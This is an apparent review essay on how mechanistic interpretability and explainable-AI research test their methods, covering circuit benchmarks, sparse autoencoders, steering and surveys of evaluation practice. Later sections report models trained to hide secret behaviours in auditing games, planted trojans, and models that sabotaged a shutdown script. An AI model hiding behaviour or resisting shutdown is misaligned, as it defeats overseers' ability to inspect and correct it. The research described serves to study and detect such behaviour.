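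An artificial task can also be the right choice for testing a method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They wrote the rules behind the proofs, so they could keep the task fixed and change only how they extracted and compared circuits. An ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the computer had broken the ties in the same order for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. This artefact would have been harder to recognise in ordinary text, where nobody knows exactly which skills a task requires.

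Easy tasks are justified as tests of a method, but success on them is not evidence that the method works on harder ones. The field still relies on them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. They therefore leave open whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another random seed.

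Success on a task also attracts more research to it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives four reasons for returning to the Mary task: the model gets some prompts wrong, answers are easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. These reasons are sensible for each new study, but together they concentrate the field's knowledge on one kind of sentence.

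### The defence of qualitative research

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argued that researchers in a young science have to begin with observations they can't yet count. Biologists had to discover cells before they could count white blood cells. Interpretability researchers don't agree on whether "features" are the right thing to look for, so they may precisely measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn gave an example from their team's work on learned features, in which summary statistics made a new training method look promising until the researchers examined the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

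One proposal is to judge a qualitative result by whether it shows structure that is too rich to be noise and could only have come from the object being studied. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was too detailed to come from the lens, so it would have been a real discovery even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and reported none of them. Its proponents make the same argument about the weights between curve detectors.

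This is a good defence of selected examples as evidence that something exists, but not as evidence of how common it is or whether an explanation is complete. The condition about other sources is also harder to meet than it looks. Olah and Jermyn exclude certain saliency maps because the structure in them may come from the photograph rather than the network. Neuron 221 would also fail the condition, since its patterns came largely from the choice of text, but the researchers discovered this only by trying other datasets. In synthetic images, structure may also come from the constraints that make them look natural.

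Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their case against summary statistics doesn't answer Casper's complaint about selection, because researchers can address it without them, by showing a random set of images next to the best ones or reporting how many prompts they tried.

### Reported success rates

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called their published examples success cases and a biased sample, and offered them as proof that certain mechanisms exist.

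In one example, a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the model planned its rhyme in this poem. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tool may have missed the features, so the figure doesn't show how often the model plans.

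Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying, and they say that the success rate is hard to quantify. Still, readers can learn from their estimate of "about a quarter" that the method usually fails, which they could not have learned from the examples.

Franco and colleagues went further by sampling 100 prompts at random and testing every signal their method found in them. A language model described each signal after reading the texts where it was strongest, and a language-model judge then checked the description against those texts and random ones. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted its own texts significantly better than the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested. They found that 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the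 largest of the three models. Passing this test shows that a description fits better than chance, but not that it is a good description. The prompts were also sampled only from the Mary task, which was itself selected.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the BERT result by using a varied collection of texts and checking that the top examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of the collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur, and it does not study weaker activations.

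Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeated in late 2025 that the field's narrow scope could lead to "cherry-picked" achievements, though they cited earlier criticism and did not count papers. Some MI papers do report how often their methods fail, but there are too few of them to show that most MI researchers do this.

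## The demand for benchmarks and strong baselines

Testing a method on a random sample of prompts can show how often it works, but not whether a simpler method would have worked just as well. To find that out, researchers have to try both on the same task. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey co-written by Casper, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) complained that interpretability had no widely accepted tasks for such comparisons. Image recognition had ImageNet, which let researchers see which ideas raised accuracy and build on them.

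The survey by Räuker and colleagues ranks tests of interpretability methods by how demanding they are. In the weakest, a researcher looks at an image generated to activate a neuron and says it looks like a cat. In a stronger test, the researcher predicts that the neuron will respond more to cats than to other things, and checks. Räuker and colleagues considered even this insufficient, because a correct prediction may have no practical use. They wanted to test whether a method helps an engineer do something, such as find a flaw that someone else has planted in the network. Whoever plants the flaw knows the right answer, so different methods can be checked and compared on the same task.

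### Planted flaws in an image network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. A smiley-face sticker made the network answer "bullfrog", and a piggy bank with the texture of jellybeans was classified as a ruler. A fork in a photograph made it answer "cicada", but only 31% of the time.

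They first tried 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger sticker, and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched its position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, the same trivial baseline against which saliency maps had compared poorly in 2018.

The next test covered nine methods that create images from scratch to reveal what triggers the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Olah's method of visualising neurons showed no compelling sign of success, and images made for internal neurons helped less than images made for the network's output. No method helped people recognise the triggers that changed an image's whole style.

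Three of the four best methods came from Casper and his collaborators, who had also designed the test. They then held an open competition, which is a good way to address this potential bias. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that outside entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard. The rules planted as trojans also tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. The test used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, so the exact ranking of methods shouldn't be given much weight.

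### Two networks to reverse-engineer

In early 2023, Casper set two challenges on circuits, which the trojan test had not involved. Researchers usually choose the networks they explain, and he wanted to remove that choice. He made up two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and asked people to work out both the rule and the network's mechanism. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within a few months.

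The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each image with one particular picture, adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very close to the picture or very far from it got one label, and those in between got the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned to detect both the picture and its opposite, and gave both the same label. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, they supported this finding with interventions and causal scrubbing.

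In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for MI. But he had published the picture as a hint, and he mentions that one person used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. So a black-box method (one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs) did as well at finding the rule, though the analysis of the internals also revealed the mechanism.

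The second network was a one-layer transformer trained to classify pairs of numbers by a deliberately awkward rule with square roots and several conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network chose its labels, but argued that nobody could recover Casper's rule from it because it hadn't learned the rule. It seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He concluded that neural networks may often interpolate like this instead of running a neat program, and that attempts to explain large models thoroughly were therefore unlikely to make much progress.

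That is a lot to conclude from one toy network trained on an arbitrary rule. The result also reflects better on the method than the asterisk suggests, because the two researchers could have imposed a tidy algorithm on the network but didn't.

### MIB and the search for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), a group that included many NLP interpretability researchers, released *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit methods. They fixed the models, the prompts and the replacement prompts used for patching, so that different teams would measure the same thing. The tasks were the familiar Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. They chose the last two because hardly anyone had studied them.

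A method ranks the connections in a model by importance, and the researchers build circuits of ten sizes from the ranking. They score each circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's performance it recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, the two overall scores are

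$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well the circuits perform and should be high. CMD measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so it should be near zero. The two metrics differ because a circuit can outperform the model it came from, as the Mary circuit did when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names.

Some of the results are below. The last column gives each method's AUROC for picking out the connections in a known circuit, which the researchers had trained a model to use to solve the Mary task.

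| Method | CMD: Mary task, GPT-2 | CMD: Mary task, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

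The gradient methods easily beat random circuits, so they find something about the model, even on tasks nobody had picked for being easy to explain. More surprisingly, real patching did badly on three of its four tests, including one on multiple-choice questions that is not in the table. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss interactions between them.

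The scores need careful interpretation. The largest circuit contains all of the model's connections and the next largest contains half, so a method that recovers nothing until it has the whole model scores $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, about the same as a random circuit. Small circuits count for little, although a person trying to understand the model would want them. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to a tenth of the connections, and everything with a fifth or more, would get a respectable 0.15.

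MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular variable. For the multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. MIB tests this with interchange interventions. In Gemma-2, averaged across layers, interventions on directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary neurons, 48% for SAE features, and 43% for the whole activation.

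SAE features did no better than neurons on most of the other variables either. On questions about a city's continent, SAE features scored 64% and neurons 63%. All methods scored at chance level when finding the carried digit in Gemma-2's two-digit additions.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fair, because the researchers selected both in the same way using the same training data. DAS leads partly because it learns its directions by maximising the same score that the benchmark uses to rank methods. Testing on new prompts would identify a direction that only fits the training prompts, but not one that works through a normally dormant pathway, as in the example of Makelov and colleagues.

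Other teams then competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or removed components whose contributions were unstable. This fits the evidence that circuits change when researchers resample the prompts, and it offers ways to address that instability.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

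Researchers often present *steering* as a practical benefit of interpretability. They find a direction or feature for a concept and increase it while the model is writing, and the model then mentions the concept. But a user can also simply ask the model to mention it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting.

They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma-2 models, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean,

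$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which falls to zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore gets nothing, and so does a jumble of words about bridges. They also tested *detection*, meaning how well each method recognises text that contains the concept, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
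| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not possible |

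Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE features at steering. Even one of the simplest possible methods, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, worked better than an SAE.

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of their poor detection came from bad labels. It didn't improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is even clearer for the probe, which was among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, came close to the best detection score. Detecting these concepts in text that a language model had written on request was evidently too easy to show that internal methods add much.

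In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the AxBench results had understated how well SAEs can steer models. They relabelled features using tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA's AxBench score but below prompting.

But LoRA's score came from the original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on theirs. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier and that LoRA might have improved too. Their result shows that the old labels were part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues had already suspected, but it doesn't establish that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning.

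They also think prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This is irrelevant to an engineer who wants text about baseball, but it matters more for science. If increasing a feature's activation makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence about what the feature does, even if prompting works better.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that beat every other activation-based method in all 12 of its comparisons, and led the strongest of them on AxBench by 0.28 to 0.32 points. Prompting still won on AxBench, but the new method beat it in all three models on three other tests, which covered truthfulness, personality traits and emotion. Whether internal methods lose to prompting therefore now depends on what researchers are trying to change.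 Some of the new method's strength comes from tuning, since choosing settings separately for each AxBench concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points.

AxBench also has limitations. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts are often very narrow because they come from SAE labels. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for only two side effects, lost fluency and ignored instructions. A method could pass both checks and still make the model less safe. Newer benchmarks cover broader behaviour and other languages, but each tests only some of what an engineer would want to know.

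### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, in 2025. It scores SAEs on eight measures, including practical ones such as whether researchers can use the features to remove knowledge from a model. Until then, most people had judged an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed the activations and how few features it needed. Karvonen's group found that improving an SAE by these two criteria didn't reliably make it more useful. But SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so the highest-scoring SAE can still perform worse than a simpler method.

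*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares SAEs with a simpler method by training probes on both SAE features and ordinary activations. The tests cover conditions where SAEs ought to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes and picking the best probe for each task did not consistently improve results. This is a stronger result than a lower average would be, because a method that usually does worse can still be useful if it succeeds where others fail.

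Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view in March 2025. The team had published Gemma Scope, the large collection of SAEs used in AxBench, so it had reason to want SAEs to work. But when it used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, they did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) open *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. Their later description, which refers only to SAEs, is more accurate. Neel Nanda was still running DeepMind's MI team when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, and he named the success of simple probes as one of the field's useful findings. By the broad technical definition, a probe is a mechanistic method. The negative results are therefore evidence against only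 one resource-intensive way of looking inside a model.

### Finding hidden behaviour

Steering and detecting concepts are only loosely related to what AI safety researchers mostly want to do, which is to find out what a model is hiding. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a secret behaviour and not to admit it, and an investigator, either a person or an AI agent, tries to discover it. Researchers measure a tool's usefulness by comparing the investigator's success with and without the tool.

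*AuditBench* (2026) used AI agents to investigate models with hidden behaviours. The most successful tools were black-box ones that helped the agent question the model in a structured way. Tools that use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the hidden behaviour came from training on synthetic documents, but made almost no difference when it came from training on example conversations. Even in the best case, they trailed the best black-box tools.

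One reason may be that models often reveal their hidden behavior. The models in AuditBench rarely confessed, but some flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary conversations. *Pando* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. It trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule based on up to ten pieces of information, and designed the task so that nobody could work out the rule from the conversation alone. The investigator has to predict the model's decisions on new cases. This gives internal tools a fair chance to improve the predictions, and *Pando* argues that a tool that struggles on such a simple problem is unlikely to cope with a real audit.

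That inference seems right when a tool fails, but less so when it succeeds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that researchers usually plant these behaviours with a short burst of narrow training, and that results can vary a lot with how the behaviours are planted. Nobody yet knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviour would also find behaviour that developed naturally.

The best evidence for internal methods comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie-detecting probe, which worked even when the text contained no clues and narrowly beat the strongest text monitor in other cases. An internal method can therefore outperform a black-box one on a safety task, as long as the comparison is limited to monitors without access to the agent's reasoning.

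### Weak evidence and lack of usefulness

Critics often conflate the complaint that an explanation may be wrong with the complaint that even a correct explanation may not help anybody. Either problem can occur without the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's account of the toy transformer is well supported but has no practical use, while a lie detector can be useful before anyone knows what it detects.

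Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the second complaint at length in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an online post about how interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt had planned to write something similar but dropped the idea when he saw the post. He did think Segerie was too quick to extend his pessimism about reverse-engineering to less ambitious uses of a model's internals.

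Greenblatt debated Nanda and others in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* He wanted a line of research to have either a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful or a task on which it was measurably improving. He thought much MI research had neither. Nanda agreed that MI wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability, but thought a promising direction could be worth pursuing before anyone could say where it would lead.

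Their main disagreement was over how much of a model researchers need to explain. One way to measure this is to replace a component with a simple program that does what the explanation says, and see how much of its contribution survives. If $L$ is the model's average error in predicting text, then

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

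where $L_{\text{average}}$ is the error when the component's output is replaced by its average. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. The explanation accounted for 77% of what the head contributed, and a more specific version for 30–40%.

The sceptics replied that on a scale like this, applied to a whole model, GPT-2 small would already score most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore score well while leaving out everything that makes GPT-4 capable or dangerous. By their rough estimate, researchers would need to explain about 99%. Nanda answered that the important differences between models are concentrated in a few places, so a partial explanation might cover them. He also suspected that some of the unexplained share came from the replacement disturbing the model.

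How much evidence researchers need depends on what they want to conclude. To show that a model isn't scheming, they would have to rule it out everywhere, and Nanda accepted that listing every feature would need something like 99.9% coverage. They need less evidence if they only want to catch some schemers that other checks miss. By July 2025, Nanda had largely settled for this second goal. Wiblin reports that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of MI probably dead and expected MI to be one useful safeguard among several.

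Nanda also described a case in which his own team explained models' behaviour by reading and rewording text, before anyone tried a more sophisticated method. Some models had sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down, which looked alarming. His colleague read the models' written reasoning and found confusion over their instructions, which also told them to finish a set of maths problems. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the sabotage stopped completely.

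Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that the whole approach is misguided. They say that if a paragraph could explain a modern model, the model wouldn't need to take up terabytes. Any short explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is an argument against trying to explain a whole model, but not against trying to explain why it did one particular thing. They also describe the returns on more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent", though their list of failures includes saliency maps, which MI researchers had set out to replace.

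They would rather put the money into representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which works with patterns across many neurons. AxBench also tested that approach's method of finding directions. The method scored 0.127 at steering, below even the SAE features at 0.165, and 0.712 at detection, barely above them. Later versions may do better, but these results suggest that the problem isn't specific to bottom-up approaches.

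In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, an NLP researcher at Stanford who helped create AxBench, defends the field. He lists cases in which studying how networks work led to better networks, such as the discovery of induction heads, which influenced the design of some later language models. He was less positive about safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit or used one in the fix.

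Potts asked for a problem in a real product that interpretability helped to find or fix. The lie-detecting probe of 2026 only partly meets this request, because Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it on models and situations set up for research.

### Objections to benchmarks

Researchers can improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that this has already happened with MIB. The paper compared a new circuit method with an older one, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, meaning that they did the task better than the full model. Overshooting raises CPR because CPR has no upper limit. On CMD, which penalises overshooting and where lower is better, the new method averaged about 0.24 and MAttr about 0.92. Choosing by CPR alone would therefore have favoured the method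 whose circuits behaved much less like the model.

The danger is real, but here a second score made it visible. Mueller and colleagues had defined both scores from the start because they knew that researchers meant different things by "faithful". They also keep one set of test questions private. A field without agreed scores is no safer, because each team can choose the measure that makes its own method look best.

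Another objection is that a benchmark fixes a field's goals before anyone knows what they should be. Olah and Jermyn worried about precisely measuring the wrong thing, and a commenter on Casper's post made a related argument for toy problems, which let people try out ideas with few resources before those ideas are ready to compete. AxBench gives this objection some support. SAE features did badly on it partly because their labels were poor, and anyone who judged SAEs by the first scores would have missed how much the results could improve with better labels.

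On the other hand, the field invested more heavily in SAEs than in any other method, and the comparisons that later made them look less promising were simple to run. Linear probes and averages of activations were already standard when the first SAEs for language models appeared. Had researchers compared SAEs with these baselines earlier, they could have kept exploring with a better idea of how likely the method was to succeed. The objection is a good reason not to abandon a young method over one bad score, but it doesn't justify leaving out the baseline.

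The hardest objection to answer is that no leaderboard can detect a wrong explanation. MIB can score which parts of a model a method selects, but not a researcher's explanation of what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) makes this point about circuit benchmarks in general and proposes a benchmark for explanations, built from networks whose circuits are known in advance.

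Researchers don't know what a normally trained network has learned, and if they force a network to learn a particular algorithm, it may not resemble a normal one. MIB shows why testing methods on networks with known algorithms is still worthwhile. On the Mary task in GPT-2, exact patching had the best CMD in the table, 0.02, but in the network with the known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than a random list did. Even when a method finds a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour almost perfectly, researchers can't tell from its high place on the leaderboard whether it would recover the right connections in a different network.

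## Whether NLP and explainable-AI research met the standard themselves

Critics who say that MI researchers skipped established checks assume that other researchers routinely ran them. By 2020, NLP and XAI researchers had published control tasks for probes, randomisation tests for saliency maps and ways to intervene on single neurons. These methods were available, but a method becomes established practice only when most researchers use it and reviewers ask for it. Several groups have counted how often researchers ran such checks.

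### Undefined goals and untestable claims

XAI researchers criticized their own field's standards before most MI research on language models began. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) and Zachary Lipton (2018) wrote that researchers did not agree on what interpretability was or what it was for. If a paper doesn't state its goal, readers can't tell what would count as failure.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, experts use the explanations in their real work. In the next, lay people do a simplified version of the task. In the least demanding, researchers involve no users and instead calculate a proxy, such as the length of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies worked best once user studies had shown that people could understand the type of model being evaluated.

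Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers trusted pictures and examples that felt right, and seldom stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They rewrote one claim in four increasingly strong versions. It concerned feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one thing, such as curves:

1. These neurons are the "foundation" of how the network works. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" is too vague.
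2. If selectivity matters, researchers should find such neurons. This is testable, but finding them doesn't show that the network needs them.
3. If selectivity is necessary, removing these neurons should lower the network's accuracy.
4. Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies on directions spread across many neurons instead, removing those directions should do more damage.

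Leavitt and Morcos took examples from both sides of the later dispute, criticising saliency maps and the study of single neurons, including Chris Olah's work. One well-known neuron in a language model seemed to track sentiment, but when other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks worked with few such neurons, and some performed better.

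By this scale, some MI research does fairly well. Wang and colleagues predicted which sentences would make GPT-2 small fail on the Mary task, which is at least as strong as the third version. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal and mechanistic research meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than attention heatmaps and similar visualisations do, but that many mechanistic explanations still fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. They base these judgements on their reading of the literature and did not count papers.

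### How XAI researchers tested their methods

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable, much the same fault that Casper found in MI. Of all the papers, 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so only about 5% of all the papers reached Doshi-Velez and Kim's highest level of evaluation.

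Evaluation practice seems to have been improving. An earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found that only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. In Nauta's sample, the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly over time, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

But many of the quantitative tests did not measure faithfulness. Papers that measured only one property of their explanations often measured agreement with what people already believed, which tests plausibility.

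The review also shows how rarely one published test was used. It covers 361 papers, including some that only applied or evaluated existing methods. About 60 compared explanations with domain knowledge, and about 30 deleted or added parts of the input one at a time and measured the change in the output. The review lists only five that randomised the model's weights to check whether the explanation changed. A low count is partly to be expected, because the best-known version of this test dates from 2018, after many of the papers, and it doesn't suit every type of explanation. Nauta and colleagues also read only the main text, so they would have missed tests in appendices. Even so, the test was clearly not routine by 2020.

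*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure of 0.7%, or 128 of the 18,254 XAI papers found in a database search. But Suh and colleagues looked for human studies only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so a paper that described its user study only in the main text counted as having none. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%, yet Nauta's group found 22% by reading the papers. The two samples differ, so the true share across XAI could be lower than 22%, but 0.7% is best treated as a minimum.

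Of the 128 studies they examined more closely, thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many papers simply asked participants whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

### The 2026 survey of 617 papers

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, presented at ICML 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They also ran the questions on papers from ACL 2025, the main NLP conference.

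| What the paper claimed to do | Machine-learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 4% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 20% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 55% |
| Compare its method with existing ones | 74% | 64% |
| Study mainly mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 27% |

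The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The model also recorded only what papers claimed, and some of the 56% may have tested faithfulness badly, so the share with a sound test is probably lower.

The 11% for formal definitions is weaker evidence of undefined goals than it looks, because the question was whether a paper gave a mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. A paper could specify exactly which behaviour it was explaining, and what would refute the explanation, and still get a "no". User studies aren't always relevant either. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods meant to help people do something, and largely exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

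Faithfulness matters to both kinds of research, so it gives the fairest comparison. The survey doesn't report faithfulness tests separately for mechanistic papers, which are among the 617, but the totals set limits. If every mechanistic paper claimed a test, the share among the other papers would be

$$\frac{56 - 19}{100 - 19} \approx 46\%,$$

and if no mechanistic paper did, it would be $56/81 \approx 69\%$. So even on the assumption most favourable to the rest of XAI, about three in ten of its papers claimed no faithfulness test.

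There may be an excuse for some of those papers. Many XAI researchers build models meant to be understandable by design, and some of them argue that such a model is its own explanation and needs no separate test. Jacovi and Goldberg disagreed and wanted these models held to the same standard as any other method.

### What people who use explanations checked

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct. Five assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three weren't sure.

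The most common check was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% had done. This again tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Only 35.3% had used a quantitative measure, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

The survey's sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents worked in academia. Only four had used mechanistic methods, while 24 had used feature attribution, which includes saliency maps. The survey therefore mostly describes how people use older XAI methods, and it suggests that even researchers did not routinely use the tests developed for those methods.

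### Whether NLP interpretability did better

NLP researchers have a stronger claim to an established practice, at least for probes. When Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, they noted that researchers already tended to compare probing results with those from random representations or to design their tasks carefully. Hewitt and Liang also found little consensus on how to design a probe.

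Other NLP researchers were more critical of early probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the probing literature soon came under scrutiny for lacking proper baselines. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that some studies compared their probes with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, which is a weaker baseline than an untrained network.

Researchers also disagreed about which control to use. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with "control functions". Later researchers showed that the two were almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

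In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used control datasets to study a different problem. They built each dataset so that a linguistic property did not help with the task the model was trained on. If a probe can still find the property in the trained model, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the task requires it. They urged probing researchers to use careful controls and baselines, which suggests that some were not doing so. There seems to be no count of how many probing papers used control tasks.

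NLP papers that explained individual predictions have a worse record. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 such papers from the main NLP conferences over seven years. In 32 of them (64%), the researchers had not evaluated their explanations or had only discussed examples informally. Twelve papers compared explanations with a known right answer, and nine used human judges, in one case a single person. The 64% without a formal evaluation is well above the third of papers in Nauta's review that relied on anecdotes alone, though the two reviews sorted papers differently. The survey also left out research on how models behave in general, which includes most probing studies.

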